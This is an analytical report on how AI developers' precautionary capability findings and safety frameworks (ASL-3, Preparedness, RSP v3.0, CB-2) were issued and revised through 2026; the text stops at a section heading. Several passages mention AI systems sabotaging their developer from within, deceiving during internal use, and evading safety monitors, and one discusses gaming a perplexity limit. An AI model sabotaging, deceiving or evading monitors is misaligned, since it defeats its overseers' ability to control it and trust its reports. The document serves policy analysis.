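By September 2026, Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 protections to its leading models for more than a year, and OpenAI had treated its own as High in biology for almost 14 months. The labels were therefore of very little use in deciding which of these models to worry about. In May 2025, the ASL-3 label was still useful for comparison, because Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 but ruled out the capability for Claude Sonnet 4.

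Information theory limits how much information a label can carry. If a developer flags half its models and never makes a mistake, each label carries one bit, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If it flags 95 per cent of them, the average falls to 0.29 bits, and if it flags all of them, to zero. The limit applies even to perfect tests, so a flag can become uninformative simply because nearly every model has the capability.

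A developer can reply that models should be flagged for as long as they have the capability. A health warning on every packet of cigarettes doesn't help anyone choose a brand, but it is still correct. Models rarely lose abilities from one release to the next, so a correct finding on one model should usually be repeated for its successor. On this view, critics should treat five flagged models in a row as repeated reports of one threshold crossing, not as five separate alarms.

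This reply is sound if the earlier model had the capability. OpenAI demonstrated Astra's hacking ability, so it would have good reason to flag an equally capable successor. The evidence on biological weapons is much less settled, and outsiders cannot tell from a long run of flags whether every model has the capability or the tests are inconclusive.

A higher level can make the labels informative again. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking, outsiders learned that it differed from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only High. CB-2 could separate models in the same way in biology. Flagging most new models at the lower level therefore does limited damage, provided that the developer has defined the next level clearly and can test for it.

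### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic originally planned to apply safeguards itself when a model reached an important threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In a February 2026 post about version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concluded that this had mostly not happened. It said the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because some models had clearly come close to them without clearly passing them.

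Anthropic called this range the "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

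This is direct evidence that precautionary findings persuade outsiders poorly, since it comes from Anthropic, which made such findings and hoped to persuade people with them. However, Anthropic attributed the problem to uncertainty and did not mention repetition. If the case for action was weak after the first finding, further findings based on similar evidence would not have made it much stronger.

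Anthropic named two other obstacles, a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of providing higher-level safeguards alone. A government concerned mainly with economic competition might have ignored even a confirmed finding. Anthropic was defending a rewrite of its policy, so it had a reason to emphasize problems outside its control.

### Are people paying less attention?

Researchers could test whether attention has faded by counting press articles about early and later findings, or by surveying the same officials after each finding. Individual reactions show how some informed readers responded, but they can't replace such a measurement.

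Some specialists welcomed the early findings. Teran, a consultant to the security organisation NTI, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for rating ChatGPT Agent High "even without definitive evidence of risk". Teran considered such precaution essential for emerging technologies and thought the real test would be how well the safeguards worked in practice.

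The findings still had official attention in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues listed them among the main developments since the previous year's *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated experts to advise on the new edition. Repetition may have helped, because similar findings from several companies are harder to overlook than one. But Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A company's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability does little to resolve that dilemma.

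Other readers had started to doubt the process behind the findings. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of a system card, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under ASL-3 but thought that its assessment process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model. This criticism was about the reliability of the process, not the number of false alarms. If people doubt that a developer's methods would catch a dangerous model, the developer can lose credibility, and flagging fewer models would not restore it.

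People may also suspect that warnings are marketing. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS expected sceptics to call Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview "publicity stunts", and accepted there could be some truth in this. But it thought dismissing the warnings would be dangerous, because the UK AI Security Institute had confirmed that the model could find and exploit flaws autonomously. Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

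A company's warning can be true even if it attracts customers, so the company's motives are not enough to decide whether to believe it. Independent tests are more useful, but they take longer for biological findings, so suspicions about those findings can last longer.

Officials were still paying attention to AI hacking in 2026, about a year after the first precautionary findings. Besides the British tests, several American states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. EU officials appear to have been less involved. CMS, citing Politico, reported that discussions about Mythos Preview had largely left out the European Union.

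These responses suggest that officials had not stopped listening to AI warnings altogether. But they followed the discovery of real flaws and a real attack, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to. So they are weaker evidence about how officials respond to a precautionary finding based on doubt.

Some legal duties apply whether or not anyone pays attention to the findings. CMS explains that the EU's AI Act and California's law both cover models based mainly on the computing power used to train them. Developers of those models must assess severe risks even if they haven't flagged the models under their own frameworks. In the EU, a developer that has signed the accompanying code of practice can release a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. The developer still relies heavily on its own evidence to determine this, so the law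 does not remove the uncertainty.

### Why the safeguards can stay

Anthropic was more positive about the effect of its thresholds inside the company. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, and has worked to improve its safeguards since activating them in May 2025. Some other companies introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons, and none of this work required the public to believe that the models were dangerous.

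Repeated findings can even make each further precaution easier to justify. Much of the work on a classifier comes before its first use, so protecting the next model should take less work. In the earlier example, where a miss was 50 times as bad as a needless flag, the cut-off for flagging a model was about 2 per cent. If reusing the safeguards makes a needless flag only a fifth as bad as before, the cut-off falls to 0.2 ÷ 50.2, or about 0.4 per cent.

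When safeguards become less burdensome, the developer should flag models on weaker suspicions than before, and outsiders will learn less from each flag. The burden falls by less if most of it comes from a classifier blocking legitimate questions, because the blocking affects users for as long as the classifier runs.

At higher levels, where safeguards may require government help, a weak signal can also prevent a developer from applying them. Anthropic could meet ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it warned that stronger protections might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report on securing model weights, which describes protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. A developer that cannot persuade a government to help may have to hold the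 model back or accept weaker security than it had planned.

### Finer levels, stated odds and deadlines

Developers could make labels more informative by adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. CB-1 and CB-2 would remain, but smaller advances would have their own triggers. For example, a developer could measure how much faster people complete a laboratory task with the model, or how often an expert has to correct the model's answers. The developer would decide in advance which results called for more protection.

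These levels would reduce a bias in thresholds that describe a finished weapon. A developer needs evidence about the whole process of making the weapon to conclude that a model has reached such a threshold, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to a single step where the model fails. If each level covered a smaller part of the process, a developer could justify a partial response with partial evidence.

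The drawback is that progress on one step may not bring anyone closer to a weapon. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the AI group did somewhat better at cell culture but was no more likely to complete all three core tasks, so a warning level based on cell culture might have produced a flag that the main result did not support. Extra tests also make false flags more likely. If a developer ran ten independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 40 per cent. And if several levels called for the same response, people would have little reason to read the extra announcements.

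A developer could instead keep the same levels and state the probability that each model has the capability. If it put that probability at 5 per cent for one model, 20 per cent for the next and 60 per cent for a third, it might apply the same safeguards each time, but readers would see that its concern had grown. Students in the road-salting experiment made better use of advice when they also saw the probabilities.

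Outsiders would struggle to check the developer's figures, though. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a flagged model has the capability at 10 per cent, and outsiders want to know whether it is closer to 30. If researchers settled five independent findings, the chance that the capability would be absent every time is 59 per cent if the true figure is 10 and 17 per cent if it is 30. Five absences would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 3.5 to 1. Findings on successive models are not independent, so a real record of five would be even weaker evidence. A developer might also understate the odds if it feared that a high figure would be used against it in court.

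Deadlines would put more pressure on developers to resolve their doubts. A finding could come with a date by which the developer must settle the question, much as American terrorism alerts now lapse unless officials renew them. But good evidence takes time. Active Site's results came out about nine months after the Opus 4 finding, too late for a six-month deadline.

The rule would also have to cover cases where the evidence was still unclear on the date. If the safeguards lapsed in those cases, a developer could escape them by not running any studies. Automatically treating the finding as confirmed would mean the developer was claiming something it had not shown. A more sensible rule would keep the safeguards in place but require the developer to publish what it had learned and explain why it was renewing the finding.

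The deadline could also sensibly cover a whole series of models, since a clear negative result for the strongest would also count for the weaker ones. Such trials are still a large undertaking. Active Site's trial allowed for about 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total and was still too small to settle the question.

### Could one number replace the labels?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that depends much less on judgement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model processes a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

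log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of zero, so lower scores are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". Pachocki measured pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

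Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether developers are testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not pass a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

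A limit like this would avoid much of the zone of ambiguity, because a developer can calculate a model's loss on a fixed text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss may also be a better measure than the computing power used in training, which the EU and California use. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed, because better methods had outpaced the growth in computing power.

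However, a score of 0.70 does not show whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is detached from tests developers can act on. Developers could use a perplexity limit to decide when to slow down, but they would still need capability thresholds to decide which dangers to guard against.

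Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, among other things. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used to illustrate the problem, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

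| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose that models became dangerous at a capability score of 140, and that developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89. The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored below 140, and allowed o1 and o3, which scored above it. It would have given the correct result only for GPT-4o.

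Perplexity was an unusually poor measure during the period these models come from. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but have improved greatly since. OpenAI made its first two precautionary findings in biology while these scores were nearly flat, so a perplexity limit would probably have missed the improvements that led to them. Such a limit might have worked better for the hacking findings of 2026, when pretraining was advancing again.

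Kaplan also warned that limiting loss could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. If so, developers could stay within the limit and still create the danger that worried Pachocki.

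Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log-probabilities add up to 120 for each. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.92, while the one that divides it into 180 has a log-perplexity of 0.67, which is already past Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and supporters of the proposal told Davidmanheim that an adjustment would not be hard.

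It would be harder to stop a developer from deliberately making its model's score look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter because it would assign zero probability to something that occurs. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but for subtler ones they might have to inspect the training data and methods, then decide what counted as gaming the measure. Larsen and colleagues still thought adopting a limit would be better than having none, partly because developers could improve the standard over time.

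Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would cover more of what matters but bring back some of the uncertainty that Pachocki's number avoids, because a model that fails to evade a monitor during a test might still manage it elsewhere.

Perplexity may be more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is dangerous. A developer could promise to run a new laboratory trial whenever its models' perplexity or capability score had improved by a set amount since the last trial. Many models would still get the same label, but readers would know when a much stronger model was due for a new trial.

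## Do precautionary findings create pressure to change the thresholds?

Developers have loosened parts of their safety frameworks several times since 2024, but repeated precautionary findings were probably not the main cause. Several of the changes came before the first finding, and Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards through more than a year of findings. Most of the pressure to loosen the frameworks seems to have come from the next thresholds up, where a finding could have required a company to stop training new models.

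### How the pressure builds

A precautionary finding makes the developer pay for safeguards and consider the next threshold sooner. Under the policy in force in May 2025, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had a capability requiring ASL-3, it had to upgrade the model to ASL-3 and, while doing so, carry out a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger protection.

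The response at the next level can be far more burdensome. The earlier example treated a miss as 50 times as bad as a needless flag, which put the cut-off for flagging a model at about 2 per cent. If the next response is 20 times as burdensome and a miss does the same harm as before, the cut-off rises to 20/70, or about 29 per cent. If a miss also does 20 times as much harm, the cut-off stays at about 2 per cent. A company bears most of the burden of pausing its own work but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to favour a higher cut-off than the public would.

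A company whose framework requires it to rule out a capability can't simply ask for more evidence of danger, but it can still reword the threshold, weaken the promised response or judge its models more leniently. These changes are easier to defend when nobody can show that a model has crossed the threshold, because the company can then argue, perhaps correctly, that the threshold was badly defined.

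Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has said he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the higher-level capabilities, because the old policy would otherwise have called for a unilateral pause or slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), published by the research organisation GovAI, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the rewrite.

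This is the most direct evidence that the pressure exists. It comes from someone who was arguing for a looser policy and had a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but it was also awkward for an Anthropic employee to admit.

### Changes before the first finding

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to obtain resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. A model would reach it by succeeding at half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically trigger ASL-3. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3.

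The same revision relaxed some rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and the revision extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In one area, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the revision replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic disclosed both lapses and said they posed minimal risk. It had a reasonable case for the longer interval, since frequent testing left its staff less time to improve the tests.

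Anthropic also made it easier to lower its safeguards in response to competitors. The 2023 policy had allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed the company to consider lower safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

But the revision also introduced the rule-out requirement that led to the Claude Opus 4 finding seven months later. A company that only wanted to avoid flagging its models would probably not have added that requirement. An outside critic concluded in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the new threshold for automated AI research was "much higher" than the old autonomy threshold, but that the weapons threshold was mostly no weaker.

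In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said the promise added unnecessary complexity because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. The promise was about to fall due, since the company released its first ASL-3 model less than two months later. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

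The following month, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium capability levels from its framework and kept High and Critical, each tied to specific commitments (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Outsiders lost a way to see smaller advances, but the two remaining levels are the ones that could hold back a release.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It would instead address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The new criteria limited the framework to risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model could therefore become extremely persuasive without reaching any threshold that delayed its release.

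This did reduce what the framework covered, but it was not necessarily a mistake. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the company "very untrustworthy on AI safety" but still thought it was right to remove persuasion. The critic was more troubled by vague thresholds and safeguards. The old framework had also promised independent audits of OpenAI's test results, a promise the critic said the company had ignored. The new one provided for outside review only when OpenAI decided a release warranted it.

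The new framework was stricter in other ways. It added safeguards against models that deceive or sabotage the company during internal use, and these safeguards later became the subject of the Midas Project's complaint. But it also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first acknowledged this publicly and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's.

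Neither company had issued a precautionary finding when it made these changes, so the changes cannot have been a reaction to repeated false alarms. The companies may still have been anticipating what later findings would require them to do.

### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

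Anthropic justified the change by going back to the threats that ASL-3 was meant to address. The biological threat was that many people would get access to an unprotected model, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Only a few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the main worry was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within, which would not require anyone to steal them.

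This argument is serious but incomplete. A stolen model could spread widely once a single thief passed it on, and models become more tempting to steal as they become more valuable. ASL-3 also had to protect every later model until one reached the next threshold, not just the model Anthropic was about to release.

The timing is the best circumstantial evidence that a company loosened its framework because of a coming finding. Anthropic did not state in its change log whether its security would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some believed it should protect the model's weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, a goal Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available.

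A deadline can also improve a rule, because staff who are about to apply the rule have to work out exactly what it requires. Anthropic could have made the change more credible by publishing it months earlier, or by having an outside auditor confirm that the company already met the old standard. Instead, outsiders had to trust its explanation. The change affected only the promised response, however, and the biological threshold did not change.

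### Version 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change to its promised responses on 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause training or release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that implied commitment and divided the safeguards into two lists, one of measures Anthropic would carry out whatever its competitors did and one of measures it thought the whole industry should take.

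The most demanding safeguards went onto the second list, including security roughly in line with Security Level 4, the research organisation RAND's standard for protecting model weights from theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections. It also promised regular Risk Reports on all its public models and some internal ones, and a public list of safety goals that it could miss without having to pause.

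Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead changed its commitments before its models reached the higher levels. According to Karnofsky, the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

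In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. Several Anthropic employees had described the policy as firmly binding, and critics who doubted this had met with scorn. Mowshowitz also listed among the policy's failures that "the requirements got changed somewhat when inconvenient", but thanked the company for announcing the change early, since silently altering the policy just before a release would have been worse.

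Williams and Freund were also critical at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after weighing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise, paused and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the exception for competitors, which would have given it an incentive to claim that its own models added little risk. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop a promise that the company would not keep, although they worried that other developers would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

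Karnofsky regarded the change as an improvement because he thought a company assesses its models more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't force it to take a drastic step. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that if no clear line halts development, risk could rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

These readings differ on whether Anthropic behaved well, but none implies that it would definitely have kept its old promise to pause. If they are right, that promise was least reliable at the levels where a pause mattered most.

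Precautionary findings probably did not start this rewrite. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, recalled that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, four months before the Claude Opus 4 finding. The finding may still have strengthened the case for it, because Anthropic then spent nine months unable to show whether the danger was real.

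### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more often than its basic biological threshold. The research threshold addresses the concern that AI systems could speed up their own development until safety work and outside oversight can't keep up.

| Version | What would reach the threshold | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | ASL-3 security |
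| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | At AI R&D-4, a written case that Anthropic had mitigated the risks from models with harmful goals |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Security research, internal monitoring and Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, defined as faster progress in AI capabilities rather than more productive researchers | As in February |
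| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly helped cause | As in February |

The 2024 version defined dramatic acceleration as two years of growth in effective computing power within one year. Effective computing power combines larger computers with better methods, and Anthropic estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was therefore 35², or roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. A company has to infer effective computing power from test results, so even this numerical threshold depended on uncertain estimates.

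The entry-level researcher threshold was the first to become difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, and had to rely on subjective assessments. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only the higher one. Of all the revisions, this one best fits the suspicion that precautionary findings create pressure to change thresholds, because Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it.

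However, Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding this response. The old policy required a written case about the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals, not a pause, and the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 no longer promises the written case, although the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

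#### The rewording of April 2026

In the February wording, "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the change as minor. In the policy's change log, Anthropic also wrote that the rewording involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

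An example in the July policy shows how much the two meanings differ. In a normal year, computing power triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two years of progress is therefore 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement, algorithms improve ninefold in a year, but computing power still only triples. Effective computing power then grows 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half years' normal progress. To reach 81-fold in a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace.

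Doubling researchers' productivity might not even double the pace of algorithmic improvement, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. Anthropic had therefore resolved the ambiguity by choosing the meaning that its models would reach later. It may have intended this meaning all along. The 2024 version also measured overall progress, so the April wording was closer to it than the productivity reading would have been.

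#### The rewording of July 2026

In July, Anthropic considered another difficult case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but an observer would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

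Under the July wording, crossing the threshold requires either that AI replace the whole research staff or that progress be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without significant help from AI. Replacing the whole staff is a far higher standard than the old one, which was set at the level of an entry-level researcher. A company whose AI did most of its research could stay below the threshold if a few human experts remained essential and overall progress was steady.

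Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic can act on acceleration it expects but has not yet observed, and AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. The company relied on expected acceleration in November, when it determined, on the basis of future models, that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that the company had warned in an earlier version of its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

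METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That date was only a week after the July rewording, so two attempts to clarify the threshold had not made it easy to tell when a model crossed it.

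The November determination is evidence against Anthropic repeatedly rewriting the threshold to avoid reaching it. It also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company would make such admissions more readily once they no longer required a pause. It is hard to tell whether removing the pause requirement led to the determination, because Anthropic's models had also improved since February, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about important risks.

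Reaching the threshold still has consequences. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it makes important redactions to a Risk Report covering a model that reaches it. Anthropic also promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic judges whether it has that lead, so this promise would be difficult for anyone else to enforce.

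### Competition, politics and better threat models

Competition explains the overall direction of version 3.0 well. Mowshowitz quotes Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defending the change on the grounds that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic and OpenAI had both added provisions about less careful rivals before they made any precautionary findings. Competition explains the May 2025 change less well, because that change concerned a few potential thieves and Anthropic justified it without mentioning rivals.

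Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Without laws that bind everyone, a careful developer bears the burden of its safeguards alone. Karnofsky agreed that political support was weak but did not consider this a recent discovery, and put more weight on faults in the policy's design. Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. A company that cites weak laws as a reason to loosen its promises is more convincing if it is also working to strengthen them.

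The difficulty of the higher safeguards is the best explanation for why Anthropic changed them before its models reached the higher levels. It also explains why the company was willing to keep ASL-3, which had proved practical. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic repeatedly reworded the AI research threshold after February 2026, when it had already replaced the hardest commitments with goals it considered achievable.

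Better understanding of the threats can explain many of the smaller changes, including the autonomy checkpoint and the April and July rewordings. If developers were only correcting mistakes, some corrections should make their frameworks stricter, and some did. Anthropic added the rule-out requirement in 2024, a state-weapons threshold in 2025 and a sabotage category in 2026, and OpenAI added safeguards for internal use. But apart from the rule-out requirement, Anthropic's additions mostly led to more analysis and reporting, while several of the rules it removed could have delayed a model.

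Precautionary findings contributed to these pressures indirectly. Findings in the "zone of ambiguity" had not persuaded governments or other companies to act, so Anthropic faced the burden of the next level alone. Karnofsky expected a unilateral slowdown in such conditions to look like crying wolf. This problem came from inconclusive evidence, so a single unresolved finding could have caused it as easily as five.

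### Do thresholds move mainly where the response is expensive?

The basic biological threshold is a useful comparison because Anthropic had already built the safeguards for it. In October 2024, the threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By February 2026, it covered models that could significantly help such people make or obtain, and also deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The July 2026 wording is the same.

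The later version is worded more narrowly. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it replaces "or" with "and", so help with only one stage might no longer meet the threshold. It also drops an explicit comparison with the online resources of 2023. But every revision kept the central idea of significant help for people with basic training. Anthropic also promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the narrower wording did not allow it to remove them.

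This supports the idea that developers don't change a threshold when the response it requires is easy to carry out. Anthropic made its largest concessions at the higher levels, where safeguards might have required a pause, and it revised CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026. But thresholds with demanding responses also tend to describe abilities that nobody has yet seen. Such thresholds are harder to write well, so developers would probably revise them more often even if the responses were easy.

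Anthropic's sabotage threshold helps to separate the two explanations. It was new in February 2026 and concerned an unfamiliar danger, AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. The promised response was undemanding, since Anthropic only had to describe the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports. By July the company had renamed the threshold but not changed its definition. If new thresholds often needed correction however demanding the promised response, this one should have been a good candidate.

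The AI research threshold is evidence against this, because Anthropic reworded it twice in the same five months even though it had already made the required response more achievable. Another reason the sabotage threshold lasted may be its loose wording. It applies once sabotage is "plausible", and accepting that is easier than measuring whether the pace of progress has doubled. With so few thresholds to compare, the difficulty of the required response seems to be one influence among several.

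OpenAI's finding on Astra shows that a company can also accept a conclusion that goes against its interests, even one that holds back large training runs. But OpenAI had clear demonstrations of what Astra could do, and a recent breach had made inaction harder to defend. Developers rarely have evidence like that for the higher biological and AI research thresholds, so they have more room to argue about the wording.

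## Did Anthropic raise its bar for novel biological weapons in May 2026?

Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May 2026. The new version requires a higher level of ability but a lower level of harm, so it is not harder to reach in every respect. Two weeks later, the company released a model that it judged to be below the new threshold but that may well have reached the old one.

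### The two wordings

Under the old wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" dangerous people make or obtain weapons and deploy them, where the damage might be "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic's example of such people was a moderately resourced team with expert support.

Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. It must be able to take the place of a world-leading specialist whom a team would have to recruit if only the AI models of 2023 existed.

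| | Old wording | Wording since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Takes the place of scarce experts |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the team can then do | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design, test, prepare and release a weapon |
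| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Suppose a team already includes a world-leading specialist, and a model halves the team's development time for a weapon. The model has helped significantly but has not replaced anyone, so it could reach the old threshold and stay below the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, would reach the new threshold but not the old one. Critics who called the new threshold strictly harder to reach overlooked this second case.

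Still, the change in the required ability probably matters more than the change in the required harm. Anthropic cannot build a weapon to find out how many people it would kill, and its published reasons for clearing models have mostly been about the models' scientific judgement and originality. Raising the required ability could easily change a decision made on those grounds, while lowering the required harm is unlikely to.

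### A clarification or a revision?

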